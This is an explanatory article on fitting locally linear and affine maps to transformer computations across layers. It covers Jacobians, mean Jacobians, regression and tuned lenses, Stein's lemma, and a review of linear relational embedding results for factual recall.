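# Locally linear approximations of computations spread across transformer layers

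## What is a locally linear approximation of a transformer's computation?

A locally linear approximation of a transformer is a matrix and a fixed vector that together approximate part of the network's computation. They agree with the network at one input and stay close to it for small changes around that input. The part may be a single layer, or it may run from an early internal state to the predicted word. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these approximations because the actual computation runs through dozens of layers with many parts in each, and a matrix is much easier to analyze. They can invert it, compare it with other matrices, or find the input directions it amplifies most. The approximation generalizes the tangent line from calculus to functions with thousands of inputs and outputs.

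### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, with no processing of its own. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state.

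The layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. Leaving normalisation aside, the output of a head at position i is

head(i) = Σ a(i, j) · M x(j), summed over all positions j up to and including i,

where x(j) is the hidden state at position j and M is a matrix of weights that training has fixed. The attention weights a(i, j) are positive and add up to one, and the head computes them by comparing the hidden state at i with the hidden states at the positions before it. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a curved function, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the usual layout a layer adds the outputs of its heads to the residual stream and then adds the output of its MLP.

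Modern models also normalise the vector before each of these steps. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the two common versions in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the hidden state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

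Much of a transformer's computation is already linear. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and M and the unembedding are matrix multiplications. The nonlinearity comes from the attention weights, which depend on the hidden states, from the MLP's activation function, and from normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the vector being normalised. Ferrando and colleagues point out that LayerNorm becomes a matrix plus an offset if we treat the standard deviation as a constant, and a head likewise becomes linear in the hidden states if we hold its attention weights fixed. The standard deviation and attention weights actually change with the input, so no single matrix reproduces the network on every input.

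### Source, target and Jacobian

Fitting a map requires choosing its input and output. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) studies prompts that name a subject and call for a fact about it, such as the instrument that Miles Davis plays. The input, or source, is the hidden state s at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer. The output, or target, is the last-layer hidden state o from which the model predicts the answer. The network computes o from s within a context c (the rest of the prompt), so the paper writes o = F(s, c), where F is the network's exact computation between the two states, including all its heads, MLPs and normalisation steps.

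The Jacobian W of F is the matrix of first derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the target changes when the j-th number in the source changes and everything else in the source stays put. For a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, W has about 16.8 million entries. The first-order Taylor approximation around a particular source s₀, with the context fixed, is

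F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀).

The approximation is the network's actual output at s₀ plus the matrix W times the displacement s − s₀. Rearranging gives Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. This is an affine map, meaning multiplication by a matrix followed by the addition of a fixed vector. Much of the literature calls both linear and affine maps "linear". When such a map takes the source directly to the target and replaces everything in between, it is called an end-to-end map.

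By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a deep network is the product of its layers' Jacobians. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) describes the textbook procedure for a plain feed-forward network, which is to run the network on a fixed input and record the slope of every activation function at the value it received. Each layer's Jacobian is then its weight matrix with the rows scaled by those slopes. Multiplying a small change in the input by each layer's Jacobian in turn gives the approximate change in the output. In a transformer, each block's Jacobian also includes an added identity matrix, because the residual stream carries the block's input forward unchanged and the block adds its output to it.

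### A worked example with two blocks

A one-dimensional example illustrates all of this. Each block computes x → x + tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The x term represents the residual stream, and the tanh(x) term represents a component. For an input of x = 0.5, the first block gives 0.5 + 0.462 = 0.962 and the second gives 0.962 + 0.745 = 1.707.

The slope of one block is 2 − tanh²(x), which is 1.786 at the first block's input of 0.5. The second block receives 0.962, so its slope must be evaluated there, which gives 1.445. The slope of the two blocks together is the product, 1.786 × 1.445 = 2.581, and the affine map that replaces them is 2.581x + 0.417.

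| Input | Linear prediction | True output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.707 | 1.707 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.965 | 1.950 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 | 2.223 | 2.167 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 5.58 | 3.96 | 1.62 |

Doubling the step from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly quadruples the error, as expected when the largest neglected term is quadratic. At x = 2, both tanh functions have almost levelled off and the true slope has fallen to 1.08, but the tangent line's slope is still 2.58.

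### Three claims about linearity

People who call a transformer's computation "linear" may mean that a linear map approximates it near one input, that a single linear map approximates it across many inputs, or that the model represents concepts as directions. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

By Taylor's theorem, a smooth function is approximately affine in a small enough neighbourhood of an input, so the empirical question is how large that neighbourhood is. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tests this for single transformer layers, using 46 randomly selected Jacobians and perturbations scaled by a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The error was consistently around 5% when the factor was below 0.1 in absolute value. This supports the approximation for small perturbations to one layer, but is little evidence about a map that spans twenty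 layers. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) presents an extreme case, in which a matrix computed for each input sequence reproduces the model's output almost exactly but, according to the paper, the matrix a short distance away will be extremely different.

The claim that one map holds across many inputs is much stronger, and calculus doesn't guarantee it. In the example above, the slope is 4 at x = 0, 2.58 at x = 0.5 and 1.08 at x = 2, so each tangent line is accurate near its own point but not over the whole range. Hernandez and colleagues apply a single affine map to every subject of a relation, which they note is reasonable only if F is almost linear whichever subject one starts from. They find that this condition holds for some relations and fails for others that the model answers just as reliably.

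There is some evidence that Jacobians at different inputs resemble each other. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) computes 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and scores every pair for the alignment of their dominant directions, with 1 as the maximum. For arbitrary inputs, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle. For prompts on a common theme, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. This looks like decent support for reusing one layer's matrix across inputs, as the paper does. However, the score compares only the output directions that each Jacobian stretches most. It ignores overall scale and the corresponding input directions, so two quite different matrices could score a perfect 1. The score also covers one layer at a time, while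 a long end-to-end map multiplies Jacobians across layers, including the middle ones, where agreement is weakest.

The claim that the model represents concepts as directions, usually called the linear representation hypothesis, is a separate one about how a hidden state encodes information. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularised the term in machine learning, calls a representation linear if its features correspond to directions in activation space. It adds that only the map from features to activations is linear, so later layers may process the activations nonlinearly. In the two-block example, the state is a single number, so the quantity x lies along a direction, but the function from input to output is still nonlinear. An affine map from source to target also doesn't require one direction per concept, since it can map a circle of hidden states to an ellipse.

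Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which all features are linear directions. (The weak version says only that some are, and the survey objects that nothing could refute it.) *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sees no conflict, since a feature can occupy a two-dimensional plane and an invertible linear map preserves planes as well as lines. According to this paper, the hypothesis can mean that a concept is a constant displacement between hidden states, that a linear readout can recover it, that a hidden state is a sum of feature vectors, or that a feature fills a subspace. On this view, the disagreement about the days of the week is largely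 about which of these claims is meant.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites Hernandez and colleagues' result on affine relation maps as support for the idea that a behavioural property corresponds to a single direction. The result is weak support for that idea, because it concerns a matrix that acts on the whole hidden state and can draw on hundreds of directions at once. Lee and colleagues have a better case for treating affine maps and directions together. Their proposed definition is based on whether an affine function of the hidden state predicts some target to within a stated error, and the target may be another hidden state. They also distinguish whether a representation has formed from whether the model uses it. A probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) can test the first, but only an intervention on the hidden state can test the second. They ask researchers to specify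 the model, location, feature and data for every claim. Similar detail would help with end-to-end maps, because calling such a map linear means little without specifying the source, the target, the range of inputs and the acceptable error.

### Why fit the whole function?

Researchers more commonly explain a transformer by breaking it into parts and looking for circuits. A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. To look for one, researchers measure how much each part matters to the behaviour and then trace which parts feed into which others.

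Activation patching is the standard way to measure this. It replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run and records how the output changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching an MLP output from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" changes the prediction from Italy to France.

This kind of work has repeatedly found that factual recall is spread across a model's components. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues cited earlier studies of interventions and attention, which suggested that retrieval involves multiple layers and attention heads. They read this literature as showing where relational information is located, but not yet what the model computes with it. They therefore approximated the function that the components jointly compute, rather than analyzing each component separately.

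In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give the most direct recent evidence of how computation is spread across layers. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only a chosen set of layers process the real entity and gave the layers in between activations from a prompt about somebody else. They then searched for sets that still produced "German" but no longer did so if any layer was removed. Across 2,000 prompts per model, these minimal paths averaged 5.91 layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding as a layer. In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in LLaMA, so the title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA.

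They also found that in 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen, a different and usually deeper set of layers could do the same work. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether the models ever use these alternatives in an ordinary run. Their method tests whole layers, so it cannot show how the work is divided among individual heads. Because they searched greedily and did not try every combination, there may well be more redundancy than they report.

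The location of recall also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early MLP layers impairs recall most in most GPT-family models and in LLaMA 3.1 8B, whereas early attention layers are central in LLaMA 3.2 3B and most Qwen models. A list of the components involved in recall in one model may therefore be of limited use for a smaller model in the same family.

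The end-to-end approach is attractive because the function from subject to answer could be simple enough for a matrix to capture, even if the list of parts behind a fact is long or, when substitutes exist, not unique. Differentiating the whole function also avoids a problem with patching that Ferrando and colleagues discuss. When an experimenter disturbs one component, others sometimes compensate, which can hide its normal role. However, the matrix doesn't show how the computation is divided among blocks. A slope of 2.581 could come from two blocks with slopes of 1.786 and 1.445, or from a single steeper one.

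We should also be cautious about the choice of source. Hochman and colleagues took the entity's hidden state at the layer where its minimal path ends, supplied it to all later layers, and filled the earlier layers with activations for a different entity. LLaMA then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in about 56%. So later tokens often depend on the hidden states at the entity's position in several layers, and a map whose only input is one hidden state can miss part of what the answer depends on.

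## How is such a map fitted?

Researchers fit these maps either by differentiating the model or by regression. Differentiation measures how the target state changes when the source state changes. Regression finds the matrix that best predicts target states from source states, using states collected from ordinary runs. For the same pair of layers, the two methods can produce quite different matrices and require very different amounts of compute.

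### The Jacobian at one input

Software such as PyTorch computes derivatives automatically. A forward pass runs the prompt through the model and stores the intermediate values. A backward pass then starts with a vector v at the target and multiplies it by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian in turn, going back to the source. The result is Wᵀv, where W is the Jacobian of the full computation from source to target. If v has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, Wᵀv is row i of W.

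The full matrix therefore takes one backward pass per output dimension. At a width of 4,096, that means 4,096 passes, and the finished matrix fills about 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. One prompt is all the data this method needs. It has no objective to minimise, because it computes the derivative exactly, up to rounding. The offset then costs almost nothing, since the forward pass has already produced F(s₀). (The detached Jacobian of *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) comes from the same procedure with some of the model's nonlinear parts frozen.)

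Forward-mode differentiation instead pushes a vector u from the source to the target and returns Wu, so it builds the matrix column by column. For a square matrix, this takes as many passes as reverse mode.

Often, though, a researcher only needs the product of W with a few vectors. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) needed only the product of the Jacobian with the hidden states of named entities, or with differences between them. To compute Wu for such a vector u, they differentiated twice. The first backward pass gives Wᵀv, which is linear in an arbitrary vector v. Differentiating the dot product of Wᵀv and u with respect to v then gives Wu. The number of passes doesn't depend on the model's width.

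### Averaging Jacobians over many inputs

A mean Jacobian is the average of the Jacobians at a set of reference inputs s₁, …, sₙ. Hernandez and colleagues use eight examples of a relation and average the offsets as well, then scale up the matrix because it underestimates how much the target changes. Rohweder and colleagues rearrange the unscaled map into a form that is easier to interpret:

prediction for s = average over i of [F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)].

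In other words, the method draws a tangent at each reference input, extends every tangent to the new state s, and averages the predictions.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) average much more widely for their Jacobian lens, over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens and over source positions and all later target positions. To save computation, they place the same one-hot vector at every target position, so a single backward pass sums the effects on all of them. Target positions before the source contribute nothing, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

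Fitting the Jacobian lens on P prompts takes about P × d backward passes for a model of width d, according to *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026). For a thousand prompts and a width of 4,096, that is about 4.1 million. The paper compares the lens with its own method of reading hidden states, which needs one forward pass over a calibration text and one regression per layer. Fitting the lens took 18 times as long in one case and 44 times as long in another, even though the time for the paper's method included reading the test sequences. Each new checkpoint of a model also needs a new fit.

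A thousand prompts may be more than necessary. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a map fitted on ten prompts revealed the intermediate concepts in a computation better than two older lenses did, and that more prompts brought only modest gains. To check whether an average has settled, one can compute it separately on two halves of the data and compare the results. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) does this for a mean over about 19,000 source positions.

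Estimating J with random vectors takes less compute. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) draws a vector c from a standard Gaussian and runs one backward pass, which gives Jᵀc at every layer and source position at once. Multiplying Jᵀc by cᵀ gives a rank-one matrix. Because c cᵀ averages to the identity matrix, the average of these rank-one matrices converges to Jᵀ as more vectors are drawn.

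The estimate converges slowly, with a typical error of about √(d/N) times the size of the matrix after N independent draws. With a width of 4,096, that many random draws leave an error as large as the matrix itself, whereas the same number of one-hot passes gives one prompt's Jacobian exactly. Random draws help with averages because each draw can use a different prompt. If the Jacobians are fairly similar across prompts, about 410,000 passes reduce the error to 10%, while the exact average over a thousand prompts takes about ten times as many.

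Some applications need only the input directions to which the output is most sensitive on average. To find these, *JLD* (2026), which studies image encoders, backpropagates probe vectors from the output to the first block for 100 unlabelled images. It then averages the outer products of the resulting gradients and keeps the top 64 eigenvectors. These directions are useful for judging which changes to an image will affect the encoder's output, but they don't specify what the output will be.

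The average can also weight some inputs more than others. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the averages with signed weights. This still gives one matrix per layer, but positions no longer count equally.

### Regression on pairs of hidden states

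Regression needs no derivatives of the model. It takes pairs (x, y) of source and target states and chooses W and b to minimise the average of ‖y − Wx − b‖². The solution is

W = Cov(y, x) Cov(x)⁻¹ and b = mean(y) − W mean(x),

where Cov(x) records how the source's coordinates vary together and Cov(y, x) records how the target varies with the source.

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (*Jump to Conclusions*, 2023) used regression to build linear shortcuts between layers. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through GPT-2 (48 layers, width 1,600), picked a random position in each, and recorded its hidden state at every layer. They fitted a matrix without an offset for every pair of layers. As a baseline, they left the hidden state unchanged, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates.

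The researchers tested the shortcuts to the last layer on 3,000 further sentences by checking whether the top token decoded from the predicted state matched the full model's. From early layers, it matched in 28% to 45% of cases. Up to layer 44, the matrix beat the baseline by more than 20 percentage points. This is impressive for a single matrix that uses only one position, though some of these tokens are probably easy to guess from the current word alone. The maps also transferred to other text with some loss. When the researchers swapped maps between Wikipedia and news sentences, agreement in a 24-layer GPT-2 fell by 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other.

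They also replaced individual parts of each layer with fitted matrices. Replacing attention did less damage than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation steps. This is surprising, because replacing attention cuts off all communication between positions in the affected layers. They suggest that much of attention's effect may occur in the early layers.

Regression takes little compute, since one forward pass gives the states at every layer and fitting a map means solving one linear system. However, it needs more examples than differentiation, which gives all d² entries of the Jacobian from one input. Each row of W has d unknowns and each pair gives only one equation per row, so an unregularised fit has no unique solution with fewer than d pairs. This may well be why regression on eight examples did worse than a mean Jacobian in Hernandez and colleagues' comparison.

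### Effects and correlations

A derivative measures how the target changes when we change the source and leave the other inputs alone, while a regression slope measures how the target differs between cases where the source happens to differ. The two can have different values even when the model is perfectly linear.

Suppose the target is y = x + z, where x is the source and z comes from another token position, and that z = 0.5x plus independent noise in the data. The derivative of y with respect to x is 1, but a regression of y on x alone gives a slope of 1.5, because x also helps predict z. The regression therefore predicts y better, but editing x leaves z unchanged, so y moves by only 1 unit for each unit of x. Such correlations are common in real text because the words in a sentence share a topic, an author and a language.

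Derivatives only describe small changes. Averaging them over many inputs reduces this problem, and under one condition the mean derivative equals the regression slope.

### Stein's lemma

That condition is that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Stein's lemma, in the form that matters here, states that if x is Gaussian with covariance Σ, and f is differentiable and does not grow too fast, then

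E[J(x)] = Cov(f(x), x) Σ⁻¹,

where J(x) is the Jacobian of f at x and E denotes the average over inputs. The left side is the mean Jacobian and the right side is the regression slope. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use the lemma to argue that the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear predictor of the model's later states.

In one dimension, the proof starts from the mean derivative, which is the integral of f′(x)p(x), where p is the density of x. If f(x)p(x) vanishes at infinity, integration by parts turns this into minus the integral of f(x)p′(x). For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², p′(x) = −(x − μ)p(x)/σ², so the mean derivative equals E[f(x)(x − μ)]/σ², which is the covariance of f(x) and x divided by the variance of x.

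The function f(x) = x³ shows how much the condition matters. Its derivative is 3x², so its mean derivative is 3E[x²]. When x has mean zero, its regression slope is E[x⁴]/E[x²]. For a Gaussian, E[x²] = σ² and E[x⁴] = 3σ⁴, so both quantities equal 3σ². For x uniform on [−1, 1], E[x²] = 1/3 and E[x⁴] = 1/5, so the mean derivative is 1 but the regression slope is 3/5.

| Distribution of x | Derivative at 0 | Mean derivative | Regression slope |
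|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance σ² | 0 | 3σ² | 3σ² |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

On the uniform range, a line through the origin with slope 0.6 predicts x³ with a mean squared error of 0.023, compared with 0.076 for a slope of 1 and 0.143 for a slope of 0. The 0.6 slope has the lowest error because it comes from regression, which minimises squared error. Very close to zero, the flat tangent (slope 0) is the most accurate of the three.

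The regression slope is also an average of derivatives, but it can weight the inputs differently. In the uniform case, the weight on the derivative at x is proportional to 1 − x², which is largest in the middle of the range and falls to zero at the ends. The mean derivative weights all points equally, so it is higher for x³, which is steepest at the ends. For a Gaussian, the regression's weights equal the density, so the two averages agree.

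One obstacle to applying the lemma to transformers is that hidden states aren't Gaussian, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge when they use the lemma to motivate a related method. Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting gap, which depends on how the output covaries with the density's departure from a Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, they find that this gap shrinks as the source layer gets closer to the target.

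The other obstacle is that the target depends on more than the source. In the example of y = x + z, the mean derivative is 1 but the regression on x gives 1.5, even if all the variables are Gaussian. The lemma guarantees agreement only if the regression also includes z. A map from one hidden state leaves out the states at other positions, so it can overstate or understate the source's effect even when the distribution is Gaussian.

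### Regression among similar states

A map can also be fitted by regression on a small group of similar states, a compromise between using one global matrix and computing a separate derivative at every input. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) applies this method to single layers in seven small models. Five are transformers (DistilGPT2 and four Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters) and two are Mamba models, which process sequences without attention.

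Yoo samples eight token positions from each of 2,000 training texts and 500 test texts, which gives about 17,000 pairs of consecutive hidden states per layer. For a given state, he finds the 64 states closest to it in direction, measured by cosine similarity. He fits a matrix to those 64 pairs by least squares and truncates it to a rank between 4 and 64. He then substitutes the matrix's prediction for the layer's real output, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the model's next-token distribution changes.

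Larger fitting errors generally went with larger changes in the output. At rank 64, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.91 in the Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 in the Mamba models, and 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that most of a layer's update is a simple transformation of each token's own state, and that the part the matrix misses disproportionately affects the model's behaviour.

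The fits were only moderately accurate. The average relative error was 0.41 for the matrices and 0.43 for small MLPs fitted to the same task, yet the MLPs disturbed the model's output about half as much. Among the states that the matrices fitted worst, with an average error of 0.62, the correlation between error and output change fell to 0.06. So where a linear map fits badly, the size of its error barely predicts how much it changes the output.

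The small neighbourhoods also make the errors hard to interpret. These models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so many different matrices fit 64 pairs perfectly. The usual least-squares solution is the smallest of these matrices. It has a rank of at most 64, and any part of a new state outside the span of its neighbours has no effect on the output. A large error could mean that the layer did something nonlinear, that it brought in information from other tokens, or that the 64 neighbours were a poor sample. Yoo likewise cautions that the leftover part doesn't isolate a single mechanism.

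### Training a map to match the output

In the methods so far, the map's target is a hidden state. A lens is meant to turn an intermediate hidden state into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, so researchers can also fit its map directly to the model's predictions.

The simplest lens, the logit lens, requires no fitting. Introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, it applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state, which amounts to setting the contribution of every later layer to zero. It works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

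The tuned lens inserts an affine map before the logit lens, with a separate matrix A and offset b for each layer. Training adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the lens's output and the model's. Each matrix starts as the identity, and training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65.5 million tokens. The model stays frozen, and gradients only need to pass through the unembedding and final normalisation. This still takes much more computation than the linear regression that Yom Din and colleagues use. But minimising KL divergence concentrates training on the errors that change the predicted probabilities, whereas squared error weights errors in all directions equally.

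The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens does, but it can also exploit correlations. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it tends to predict the final answer from early clues and skip the intermediate steps. A lens based on derivatives is less prone to this because, as *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes, it comes from the model's own linearisation and has no decoding objective.

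The tuned lens picks up more than correlations. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions it relied on most and removed them from the model's hidden states. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output.

### Offsets, rank and regularisation

The offset often accounts for more of an affine map's performance than one might expect. Later layers add vectors to the residual stream whose average is not zero, and an offset can supply that average whatever the source is. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5 the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset alone, which predicted common tokens regardless of the input. Rohweder and colleagues note a similar problem in maps for factual relations, where the constant part can dominate and give much the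 same answer for every subject. A fair test of any affine map should therefore include a constant prediction as a baseline.

Whether to keep the offset depends on the map's purpose. A map meant to reproduce the model's output needs the offset. The Jacobian lens leaves it out because it is meant to show what a particular hidden state contributes.

Rank truncation simplifies the matrix W by keeping only the largest pieces of its singular value decomposition, which writes W as a sum of rank-one matrices. Each piece takes the source's component along one direction, scales it, and outputs it along one direction of the target. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the rank-r matrix closest to W, but not necessarily the one that predicts best, because the source may vary little along the directions that remain. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) avoids this problem by training two thin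 matrices directly on prediction error. Their rank is 1% of the model's width, so together they have 2% as many parameters as a full matrix. Truncation also matters when inverting a map, because the inverse most amplifies the directions with the smallest singular values. Hernandez and colleagues discard those values when they use an inverse to edit a model's answer.

If the source hardly varies along some direction, regression can't estimate that direction's effect precisely, and noise can produce a huge coefficient. Ridge regression, a form of regularisation, adds a penalty λ‖W‖² to the squared error, which replaces Cov(x)⁻¹ with (Cov(x) + λI)⁻¹ and shrinks those coefficients towards zero. This usually improves prediction, but it can mislead when estimating causal effects, because a small coefficient may only mean that the source varied little along that direction in the sample.

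### Choosing a method

The table gives rough costs for a model of width 4,096, using the sample sizes discussed above where a method depends on them.

| Question | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| What would a small change to this state do in this prompt? | Jacobian at one input | 4,096 backward passes |
| What would a change in one given direction do? | Jacobian–vector product | A few passes |
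| What does a change do on average across contexts? | Mean Jacobian | 4.1 million backward passes for 1,000 prompts |
| Can one matrix replace these layers? | Least-squares or ridge regression | Forward passes for several thousand pairs, then one linear solve |
| How does a layer treat states like this one? | Neighbourhood regression | Similar forward passes, then a small solve for each state |
| What is the model going to predict? | Map trained on the output distribution | Forward passes over 65.5 million tokens, plus training |

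A method that does well on one of these questions can do badly on another. When Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens matched the model's next-token distribution best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. But the Jacobian lens was the best of the three at finding the intermediate concepts in a computation, and the tuned lens was the worst.

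## Can one affine map reproduce how a model recalls a relation?

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a single affine map can replace everything a language model does between reading a subject and predicting the object that completes a fact about it. Their map is based on the linear relational embeddings that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2001, which represent each entity as a vector and each relation as a matrix that turns the subject's vector into the object's. Hernandez and colleagues add an offset and keep the name linear relational embedding (LRE). Unlike Paccanaro and Hinton's model, a transformer is not designed with this structure, so if an LRE fits one, the structure must have emerged during training.

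### Fitting the map to eight examples

As before, the source s is the subject's last-token state in a chosen layer, and the target o is the last-layer state that yields the object's first token. For each relation, the researchers randomly draw eight subject–object pairs. The prompt for each pair begins with the other seven as completed examples, which makes the model more likely to continue "Miles Davis plays the" with an instrument than with another plausible word.

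W and b are the averages of the Jacobians and offsets from the eight prompts. Averaging is justified if

F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s),

where the error ε and its derivative both average to zero over subjects. That is a strong assumption, because it rules out any nonlinearity that distorts the slope in the same way for every subject. Normalisation does distort it this way, so the final map includes a correction factor β, which is greater than 1:

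LRE(s) = βWs + b.

The main score is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model have the same top prediction.

### Why the slope comes out too small

Because of normalisation, making s longer barely changes what later layers receive. The model also normalises o before it predicts a token. Hernandez and colleagues therefore expected the Jacobian to predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size, and they found that it underestimates the size.

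A two-dimensional example illustrates why. Suppose a network does nothing except scale its input to length one. We take the Jacobian at s₀ = (1, 0) and want to predict the output for s = (0, 1), which is (0, 1). At s₀, a small sideways change passes through to the output, but a change in length has no effect. So W keeps the second coordinate and deletes the first. Since Ws₀ = 0, the offset b equals the whole output at s₀, which is (1, 0). The map then predicts

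Ws + b = (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1).

This is only halfway between the old answer and the new one, because the offset still contributes the old answer in full. With the correction factor, the prediction is (1, β), which points closer to the new answer as β grows. At β = 2.25, it has turned 66 of the 90 degrees needed.

The researchers also measured the effect directly by integrating the true derivative along the straight line between two subjects' states and comparing the result with the change that W predicts. The true change was about 2.5 times the predicted change for the sports that athletes play, 3.1 times for the categories that objects belong to, and 4.2 times for capital cities. The ratio in the two-dimensional example is 2, so repeated normalisation or other nonlinear steps probably also contribute.

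The correction raised average faithfulness on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 0.43 with β = 1 to 0.59 with β = 2.25. Faithfulness was 0.52 with β = 5 and 0.17 with β = 0, which leaves only the constant offset.

Hernandez and colleagues use one β per model, but the best value seems to depend on the data. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) found that β = 7 worked best for GPT-J on a different set of word pairs. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) chose a separate β for each relation so that a shared value wouldn't disadvantage some relations.

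### Which relations fit

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Twenty-six relations are factual, eight are commonsense (such as the colour of a fruit), six are linguistic (such as the past tense of a verb), and seven concern biases (such as the gender that people associate with an occupation). The researchers tested GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, each only on the facts it got right. For GPT-J, that was about half of the dataset.

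They report robust maps for 48% of relations. This matches the individual scores for GPT-J, where 22 of 46 relations have a faithfulness above 0.60. The table shows a selection of these scores, along with the success rate of the edits discussed below.

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective → comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Occupation → gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
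| Country → largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Athlete → sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Musician → instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| City → country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Star → constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Product → company | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Company → CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Some of the high scores overstate the affine map's success. When a relation has only two possible answers, random guessing is right half the time, so the score of 0.77 for the gender associated with a personality trait is only a moderate success. Using first tokens also inflates some results. For GPT-J, the dataset's 69 universities have only 37 distinct first tokens, because many of their names start with "University of".

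The results are otherwise fairly stable. The scores level off after about five examples, and four different wordings of the question about capital cities gave scores between 0.84 and 0.87. A map fitted on prompts with examples also works about as well on hidden states from a prompt that contains only the subject. This suggests that the subject's state carries the relevant attribute even when no earlier text hints at the relation.

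The worst failures involve names. GPT-J can name the CEOs of dozens of companies, but the map reproduces its answer only 6% of the time. The figures for people's fathers and mothers are 7% and 14%. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model recalls these facts in a more complicated, nonlinear way. They suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

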